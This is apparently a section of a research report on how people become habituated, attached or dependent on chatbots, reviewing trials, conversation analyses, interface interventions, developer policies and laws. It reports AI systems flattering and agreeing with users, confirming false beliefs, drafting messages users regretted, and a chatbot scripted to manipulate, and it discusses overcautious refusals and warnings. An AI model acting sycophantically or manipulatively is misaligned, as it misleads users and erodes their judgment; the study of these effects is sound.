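People who ask a chatbot for help over many months may form a habit, grow attached to the chatbot, lose a skill or become dependent. Surveys and conversation records show that some people struggle without AI. Trials have not yet shown that ordinary use makes people dependent, partly because most trials had no group that went without a chatbot.

### Habit, attachment, loss of skill and dependence

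Habit, attachment, loss of skill and dependence can each occur without the others. Suppose the woman in the earlier example has used her chatbot for six months. She opens it each morning before thinking about whether she needs it, which is a habit. She tells it about her day and feels comforted, so she may be attached to it. She used to write to her sister without help and now finds it hard, which is a loss of skill. If she becomes distressed or can't get through the day when the service goes down, she is dependent.

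| | What it means | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Turning to the chatbot automatically | Usage records, questions about frequency |
| Attachment | An emotional bond with the chatbot | Questionnaires about closeness, comfort and separation |
| Loss of skill | Doing a task worse alone than before | Tests without AI, before and after a period of use |
| Dependence | Difficulty functioning, or distress, without the chatbot | Questionnaires, signs in conversations |

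Psychologists use "attachment" more strictly than most people do. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption* (Dolan, 2026) describes four functions of an attachment bond: a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them when upset, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and feels distress when they are apart. In its strict sense, addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing it despite real harm.

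Dolan reports on a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of chatbots and social robots with these definitions in mind. They concluded that people form bonds with AI that matter to them, but that the studies don't show true attachment or a distinct addiction. In one of the 12, a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot. That fits the function of turning to someone when upset, but doesn't show the other three.

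The review was not exhaustive, so it leaves open whether some users would meet the full definitions. There is some evidence of distress at separation. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research on users of the companion app Soulmate, some of whom reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when it shut down.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how often worrying reliance goes along with harm. They analysed 114 conversations, excluding role-play, that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, another companion app. They looked for signs of relying on the AI compulsively, exclusively or at the expense of one's own judgment. At least one such sign appeared in 72 conversations (63.2 per cent), though in only 9.8 per cent of users' messages. Harm was visible in 12 conversations (10.5 per cent), so at least 60 of the 72 with signs of overreliance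 showed no harm, although a transcript can easily miss harm that happens away from the chat.

### Young adults who call themselves dependent

Existing questionnaires may overlook people who feel dependent on general assistants. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four of them, about a quarter, agreed that they were dependent. Yet on average these 74 disagreed with the statements researchers use to measure dependence. The table gives the median answer in each group, where 1 is the strongest disagreement.

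| Statement | Scale | Called themselves dependent | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| I always need chatbots to be available | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| I could not bear to lose access | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |
| I rely too much on chatbots | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| I feel uneasy, anxious or upset without them | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |

Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires, which borrow heavily from research on addiction, don't match young people's experience. But some participants may have used "dependent" to mean only that they used chatbots a lot. A few people in the group may also have scored high, since a median doesn't show variation.

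People who called themselves dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length did not differ reliably between the two groups. Some laws on AI companions treat long sessions as the warning sign, which would miss a person who asks thirty quick questions a day.

In their own words, participants attributed dependence to using AI constantly, wanting to save time, and letting AI think for them. Their examples cover several of the changes in the first table. One participant turned to AI first whenever they had a question, which sounds like habit. A programmer who had gone from writing code to reviewing it felt their coding ability weakening. Another participant felt they had to talk to a chatbot before making a decision, which comes closest to dependence as defined here. A student who gave their schoolwork to AI reported getting better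 grades but learning less.

Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship-related reasons. The feeling of dependence in this group therefore seems to come mostly from using chatbots for schoolwork, decisions and everyday questions, the kind of help an enthusiastic answer about AI in daily life recommends. The survey can't show that using chatbots caused the feeling, because people who already doubted their abilities may have used them more.

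### Five days of relationship advice

Trials can give better evidence about causes, because researchers decide who gets which chatbot. For *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind randomly assigned 992 people to one of three versions of a chatbot and had them talk with it about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The first kept no information between sessions, the second received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third received a profile drawn from a questionnaire.

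People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, by about 0.15 points per session, and became more willing to take its advice, by about 0.08 points. They also found it more competent and more useful. Closeness rose at about the same rate in all three groups, so it didn't depend on the chatbot knowing anything about the person.

After one session, people with either personalised version were less willing to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the profile. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions about how to personalise replies may have caused the difference in that group. The group with the profile caught up over the following days.

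After the last session, the researchers tested overreliance. Participants were asked to think of alternative uses for a household item and could accept suggestions from an AI, some of which were impossible. They believed their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. The groups also didn't differ in self-efficacy, a person's general belief that they can handle difficulties.

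These results show that personalisation made little difference, but they don't show that five days of AI advice had little effect. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so if using one had made all of them more credulous or less sure of themselves, the three groups would still have looked alike.

The lack of a group that used no AI also makes the trial's most worrying result hard to interpret. By the end, people who had used the version without personal information or the version with memory were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile showed no such fall with friends or experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a file of facts seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. However, the difference between this group and the one with no personalisation was statistically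 reliable only for experts and fell just short for friends. It is also unclear why comfort fell in the other groups, since spending a week going over one's relationships might make anyone warier of asking friends for advice.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

A longer trial, run jointly by MIT and OpenAI, measured dependence itself. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a way to chat (typing, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and a kind of topic (a set personal topic each day, a set impersonal one, or anything they liked).

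The researchers measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, with questions about needing the chatbot and feeling distressed when separated from it. The average after the first week was only 1.45. The researchers had no earlier score, so they could not measure any change during that first week.

The type of chatbot and the topic of conversation made small differences. People who talked to the neutral voice ended up 0.07 points less dependent than people who typed, and people who talked to the expressive voice 0.11 points less. People given a personal topic each day ended up 0.06 points less dependent than those who chose their own topics, though slightly lonelier. In Kirk and colleagues' British trial, emotional conversations increased reported reliance, but the comparison was with conversations about politics, not with topics people chose themselves.

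Even these comparisons are less reliable than random assignment suggests. Fang and colleagues adjusted the results for daily time spent with ChatGPT, which was itself affected by the type of chatbot. People typed for an average of 4.35 minutes a day but talked to the expressive voice for 6.16. If longer use increases dependence, the adjusted results leave out part of the harm that a more engaging voice does. The advantages of the voices also shrank or disappeared at high levels of use.

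The trial's evidence about heavy use is correlational. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it beyond the five minutes. A man whose marriage is ending might talk to a chatbot for twenty minutes a day and become lonelier, but he might have become just as lonely without it. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial also ended up more dependent, which could likewise be due as much to their own characteristics as to the chatbot.

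Across the whole trial, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers required, so the trial provides little evidence about people who use a chatbot throughout the day.

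### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Repeated use could also make people dependent indirectly, by making the alternatives less appealing. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested this in a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. Each person who used AI had 12 conversations. Cheng and colleagues had already shown that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot affects how people see a dispute.

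One group used a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, a second used a neutral version, a third used a version that challenged their views, and a fourth had no chatbot. The topics involved possible bad decisions, such as neglecting sleep, refusing to help someone or ending a friendship, so that a chatbot's agreement could do some harm.

People with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, but the chatbots were randomly assigned. The result doesn't show whether the agreeable chatbot left people worse off than no chatbot would have, because the chatbot users reported their satisfaction during the three weeks, while people without a chatbot filled in only the first and last questionnaires.

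Ibrahim and colleagues think the agreeable chatbot raised people's standards for being understood. People who used the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was 0.13 points among those who used the agreeable one. The agreeable chatbot's users also had a weaker preference, by 0.37 points, for asking friends and family for advice instead of the AI. The narrower gap in feeling understood statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the effect on satisfaction. However, the researchers didn't assign people to feel understood, so this part of the explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

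Another explanation is that an agreeable chatbot turns people against whoever they are complaining about. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the researchers found no increase in blame after one conversation about a conflict, though twelve conversations might have a different effect.

One of the shorter experiments suggests how such a preference could begin. After a single conversation about a personal problem, people who had used the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. The woman in the example might close the app feeling there was little point in ringing a friend about her sister.

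None of this shows dependence, because the trial didn't test whether people struggled when they lost the chatbot. But someone who gradually stops turning to friends has fewer people to turn to if the chatbot becomes unavailable. People felt better after talking to the agreeable version than after talking to the others, though their emotional well-being over the three weeks was no different. In another of the experiments, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to pick it because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to, and they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

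### Losing the ability to work alone

To show that AI has weakened a skill, researchers need to test people without AI before and after a period of use, and compare them with people who didn't use it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports before-and-after tests of this kind, which measured how well 67 people could tell real news from fake in three sessions over four weeks.

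In each session, people judged four headlines with pictures on their own. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and finally judged new ones alone. While they had the chatbot, their accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. The change in what they could do alone depends on which test one looks at:

| Test without AI | Change from the first session to the last |
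|---|---|
| At the start of a session, before using the chatbot | −6.8 points (could be chance) |
| At the end of a session, just after using it | −15.3 points |

The larger figure compares the test taken after using the chatbot in the last session with the one taken after using it in the first, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline since before the study started. The test at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. It shows no clear evidence of a decline, but no sign of learning either. About a quarter of participants felt they were improving.

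The larger fall in accuracy came almost entirely from fake stories. Accuracy on real ones stayed about the same, so people had not simply started to believe everything, which would have made them better at recognising real stories. Rani and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the chatbot and struggled immediately after losing it, or that they may have been tired. By the third session, they had sat through many rounds of persuasion about news pictures and may have stopped trying. The study had no group that did the same tests without a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the decline was due to boredom.

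Some evidence also comes from professional work. MIT News mentions a 2025 study in which doctors who had used AI became worse at detecting cancer on their own. This is the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned of in automated plants. It is more serious for doctors than for people judging headlines in a survey, because patients depend on doctors to notice what the software misses.

Losing a skill doesn't always matter, and it isn't the same as dependence. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Few of them have lost anything they need. Losing a skill is worse when people use it to judge the AI's output, because they become less able to notice its mistakes as they rely on it more.

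### Signs of dependence in 1.5 million conversations

Trials usually assign volunteers a few minutes of chatting a day, so they probably miss the most troubled users. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for these users in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

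The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. The table illustrates each one with the quarrel between the sisters, and its last column gives Anthropic's figures for how often severe cases occurred.

| Kind of distortion | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality: the user may come to believe something false | The chatbot confirms that her sister is plotting against her | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
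| Value judgment: the user hands over moral judgments | It rules on whether she is a bad daughter, and she accepts the verdict | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action: the user hands over decisions that express their values | It writes a message breaking off contact, and she sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

A conversation had to go further than these examples to count as severe. In severe cases involving action, the user had to be handing over many decisions in different parts of life. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

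Severe cases made up less than one in a thousand conversations for each kind of distortion, but the rate depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind. The figure was about 5 per cent for society and culture and for health, and below 1 per cent for software development, which accounted for roughly 40 per cent of use. The average across all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly uses a chatbot for personal advice. The researchers calculate that, at 100 million conversations a day, even the low rate of severe cases for reality distortion would mean about 76,000 cases daily.

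These figures describe potential, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did afterwards. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had actually adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent, signs that they had acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, feeling that the words weren't theirs. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot.

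Claude seldom had to push people in these conversations. Users asked what to do, whether they were in the right and what to write, and they usually accepted its answers. When Claude helped distort someone's view of reality, it mostly did so by agreeing with them, and rarely by inventing information. This is an extreme form of proxy control, in which the chatbot acts for someone in matters that call for their own judgment.

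The researchers rated dependence separately because relying on a chatbot doesn't by itself distort anything. Severe reliance, where a person seemed unable to function without the AI, appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. To see what reliance looked like, the researchers grouped 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of it into 70 clusters. In one severe cluster, people consulted Claude over 40 to 300 or more exchanges about medicine, law, parenting and work, and even asked whether to shower or eat first. They worried about message limits and lost conversations. Some dismissed therapy or their families as unhelpful.

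Most people in these clusters had some support from others, but with gaps that Claude seemed to fill. In about a quarter of cases, other support had collapsed. A smaller group relied heavily on Claude despite having strong support, so isolation can't be the whole explanation. The conversations also don't show whether the reliance or the loss of support came first. Someone may turn to a chatbot because their family has stopped listening, or they may stop talking to their family because the chatbot is easier.

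The rate of 1 in 2,500 is a share of conversations, not people. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether many people had shown severe dependence once or a few had shown it repeatedly.

The ratings are approximate. The model's rating was within one level of the human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe would still meet that standard. The initial filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

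### Why people rate these conversations highly

People may not complain when a chatbot takes over their decisions. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average. This was true for all three kinds of distortion.

This makes sense because people rate replies before they see the results. If the woman asks for a message to her sister, a fluent, forceful one seems to solve her problem, while a reply that asks what she wants from the relationship leaves her with work to do. She gives the message a thumbs up before her sister has read it.

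Ratings were different when there were signs that people had acted. The share of thumbs up fell below average when users seemed to have made judgments or taken actions that went against their own values. Someone might regret sending a cruel message, for example. The share stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because they still thought the beliefs were true. Someone wrongly convinced that their colleagues are spying on them may remain grateful to the chatbot that agreed.

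The fall in ratings is less informative than it seems. The researchers often identified harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs up. The people who rate conversations may also differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

Among these rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. People may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with AI. They may also have complained less about basic failures as models improved, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of what they rated.

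Training assistants on people's ratings could encourage the wrong behaviour. The researchers tested this on a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out replies that take over a user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to select the highest-rated answer from increasingly large sets of these answers.

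The share of chosen replies that took over the user's judgment stayed roughly the same however many answers the preference model could choose from. If the model had reliably penalised such replies, that share would have fallen as the number of answers grew. Suppose half of the possible answers to a prompt make the user's decision for them. A model that always avoided those answers would pick one only when it had no alternative. That would happen half the time with one answer to choose from, and 0.5⁴ of the time, or about 6 per cent, with four.

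The likely reason is that preference data mostly records what people think of a reply when they read it. A reply that makes the decision and one that helps the user make it can both seem helpful at that moment, and the data doesn't capture later regret. The preference model didn't strongly favour replies that make the decision either, though raw thumbs-up ratings might have led it to. The test has weaknesses, since the prompts were artificial and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent, sometimes rating advice highly just because the reply added that the user knew best. But if the result holds for real conversations, a developer could use this preference model to improve an assistant's answers in many other ways and leave almost unchanged how readily it decides for people.

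## What reduces overreliance and dependence

People follow fewer wrong answers when they have to think before seeing the answer, can check it easily, or get a warning at the right moment. None of these changes reliably eliminates overreliance, and some also lead people to reject good advice. Most of the experiments lasted a single session, so they provide little evidence about how to reduce dependence.

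### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts someone who might otherwise accept an answer automatically. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with an AI adviser.

The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

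When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent across the three forcing designs. On these questions, people chose the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately, 27 per cent with forcing and 49 per cent without any AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. The three designs produced similar results, and the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

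Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing (57 per cent) as without it (56 per cent). People gained 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, so they must have lost about 5 points on the rest. They apparently rejected more right suggestions as well as more wrong ones.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. They trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Across the designs, people who liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses the design its users prefer could therefore leave them more exposed to errors.

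Forcing doesn't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. But deciding first takes little effort to try, and users can do it without the company's help. The woman in the earlier example could write down whether she would refinance, and why, before asking the chatbot.

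### Why explanations can make overreliance worse

Explanations may not help people catch mistakes, because they usually support the answer given, whether it is right or wrong. People who don't examine an explanation may take its mere presence as a sign of competence.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested AI explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

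On the beer reviews, people were 89 per cent accurate without explanations of the AI's recommendations and 88 per cent accurate with them. The difference was small because explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same pattern appeared on the logic questions. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

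Bansal's team also tried showing people an argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less on those questions, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting a wrong answer could help only if they then found the right one.

Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) showed this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit, and for some participants it also highlighted a route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

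Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, but made no difference in small ones, which people could easily solve themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because following them took too much effort. In terms of the earlier rule for when checking is worth the effort, the highlighted route reduced that effort. Larger bonuses also reduced overreliance, as payment with feedback did in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

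In one version, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version followed none of the wrong answers. But software that can mark an error this clearly has already detected it and could withhold the answer. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer rarely makes the error this obvious.

### Links to sources

A link to a source may be the closest a chatbot can come to a highlighted route. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the right final answer.

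| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, whereas sources helped in both cases. Which combination is best depends on how often the chatbot is right. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that is right a share *a* of the time, sources alone would do better than both together when

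73.4*a* + 31.8(1 − *a*) > 79.9*a* + 23.1(1 − *a*), or *a* < 0.57

With a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time, people would be about 77 per cent accurate if they saw both explanations and sources, and 71 per cent if they saw sources alone. Leaving out explanations would therefore make sense only if the chatbot is unreliable, or if accepting a wrong answer does far more damage than rejecting a right one.

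Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Some participants also treated a missing link as a warning sign. The links in the experiment were real and mostly relevant, but this habit would mislead people if a chatbot attached irrelevant or invented sources to its wrong answers.

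If a chatbot tells the woman she can repay her loan early without a penalty, giving her the clause number in her own agreement would let her check the claim in a minute, while a link to a general article about loans would not be enough to confirm it.

### Disclaimers and well-timed warnings

A disclaimer can help, at least at first. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 400 people answered two logic questions and estimated two quantities, such as the number of jellybeans in a picture. Everyone answered alone first, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, a third saw uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw reasoning that did not state the answer. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

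| | Plain advice | Reminder to verify | Uncertain words highlighted | Answer left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Did not switch to wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |

Deciding first is not enough by itself, because people who had committed to their own answer and then saw plain advice still switched to wrong advice 56 per cent of the time. All three changes made people more resistant to wrong advice, but also made them find the advice less helpful. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and none of the changes improved it on the estimates. Each person saw only four pieces of advice, so the reminder was still fairly new to them, and regular users might learn to ignore it.

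More demanding prompts are not always better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether to accept its draft. Asking one group to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking another group to consider what would happen if a step in the plan changed was less effective, although participants found it more helpful. Combining the two exercises brought no clear benefit.

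Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings given during a conversation. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate AI program monitored the conversation, and an animated dog warned some participants when the program detected manipulation.

People followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations when they received no warnings, and 53.7 per cent when they were warned at the moment of manipulation. When they also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0 per cent, which was not reliably different from either of the other figures. Teaching people about manipulation beforehand had no significant effect, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

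The warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Eighty per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Participants flagged only 4 per cent of the flattering or overly agreeable messages, yet followed 77 per cent of the recommendations that came with them. Asking users whether they feel manipulated is therefore a poor way to test whether a protection works.

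Software could time its warnings better if it could recognise overreliance from people's behaviour. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors. When planning a trip to Copenhagen, people who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few errors copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text. They were also more likely to start by reading the task carefully.

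These patterns varied between tasks, and some came from fewer than ten people. The researchers have not shown that warnings based on them would help. Personal advice would also leave fewer traces, because someone who acts on it may close the app and make a phone call.

Telling people that an AI has its own values may also reduce reliance. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* reports an experiment in which 149 people in India and the United States wrote short essays with an AI's suggestions. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions on subjects such as religion and trust. Seeing the chart reduced the share of text that came from the AI by an average of 20 per cent. Essays about one's favourite food have no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people relied on the AI more appropriately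 or just less.

### Training an assistant to agree less

Besides changing the interface, developers can train the assistant to answer differently. The most detailed public account of an attempt to do this for personal advice is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6 per cent, people asked for personal guidance, meaning advice on what they should do in their own lives. Of these guidance conversations, 27 per cent were about health, 26 per cent about careers, 12 per cent about relationships and 11 per cent about personal finance.

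Another Claude model then classified the replies as sycophantic or not, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position under pressure and gave only deserved praise. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent about spirituality. In typical cases, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped the user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

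Anthropic concentrated on conversations about relationships because they included the largest number of sycophantic ones. The percentages imply that about a third of all sycophantic conversations were about relationships (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09). Users also disputed Claude's replies in 21 per cent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent elsewhere. The rate of sycophancy was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't.

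Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations in which a user criticises Claude's assessment or gives a lot of one-sided detail. During training, the model wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's written principles.

To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. The test is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

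The new training data may have caused the drop, but the comparison can't establish this. Many things change between one model and the next, and Anthropic did not train an otherwise identical Opus 4.7 without the new conversations. The improvement on other subjects could mean that the effect of the new data generalised, or that an unrelated change made the model less sycophantic overall. The choice of conversations could also have favoured the new model. If some of them were Opus 4.6's own failures, the test was biased against Opus 4.6.

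The test used only conversations that had already gone wrong, so halving the rate on it doesn't mean that sycophancy fell from 25 to 12.5 per cent in everyday conversations about relationships. Anthropic also didn't measure whether people relied less on the new model. It notes that transcripts don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or who the person would have asked instead.

### What developers' rules allow

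OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their assistants should behave. Both documents oppose sycophancy, but they approach reliance differently. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

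In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to its Model Spec. It directs the assistant to support people's connections to the wider world, even if they see it as a companion, and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The section gives clearer direction on loneliness and relationships than Anthropic's test, which also covers practical dependence, such as losing the ability to write one's own emails.

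Anthropic's test is harder to apply. The woman would probably endorse relying on a chatbot for meal plans but might not endorse relying on it for every message to her sister, and a single request doesn't reveal that. The assistant could ask whether she wants a finished message or help writing her own.

Written rules don't show how an assistant behaves, and there are few published tests of emotional reliance. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations involving emotional reliance. Mental health experts rated the replies, so the result shows that the model followed the company's policy more closely, not that any user became less attached. Anthropic says it has begun to monitor whether Claude preserves users' autonomy and reports on this when it releases new models.

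### Is it paternalistic to steer people away from AI?

An adult who asks for a script for a phone call has not asked for a lesson in handling conflict. If the assistant keeps recommending friends and therapists instead, its developer is in effect deciding how that person should live. The recommendation may also be useless, because Anthropic found that some people told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. For them, the realistic alternative may be no help at all, and the breakup chatbot *overit* helped people recover sooner than they would have without it.

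This is a good argument against refusing to help and against attaching warnings to everything. It is a weaker argument against giving sources, stating limits plainly, or asking what the person wants, because these leave the choice with the user. Every default answer influences people, whether it mentions only AI or a paper calendar as well. Some users also object to their own reliance. Many participants in Cheng, Lam and colleagues' study were unhappy when they saw how often they had left personal judgments to AI, and some Claude users regretted sending messages Claude had written.

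People with no other source of help need more care because a refusal harms them most, as does a wrong answer that nobody else will correct. An assistant can answer them fully, tell them which signs would make the problem urgent, and suggest free services as well as paid ones. Only 22 per cent of people in Anthropic's guidance conversations mentioned seeking support elsewhere. The others may have had support without mentioning it, so an assistant can't safely assume that someone does or doesn't have other help.

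Extra steps also help some people more than others. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, these steps raised the rate of fully correct answers on questions where the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among everyone else, the rate rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Ibrahim and colleagues propose adding friction only at critical decision points, which would limit the burden on users. A user could then get a recipe immediately but would have to pause before refinancing a loan.

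### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output and still did worse when it contained errors. The EU has also postponed the requirements until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. A general chatbot that suggests meal plans would not normally count as high-risk.

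California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

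Neither law deals directly with an ordinary assistant that recommends AI too readily.

### A better answer

The invented reply quoted earlier contained a promise of control over time and feelings. The following version, also invented, answers the same question, "What is the purpose of AI in everyday life?"

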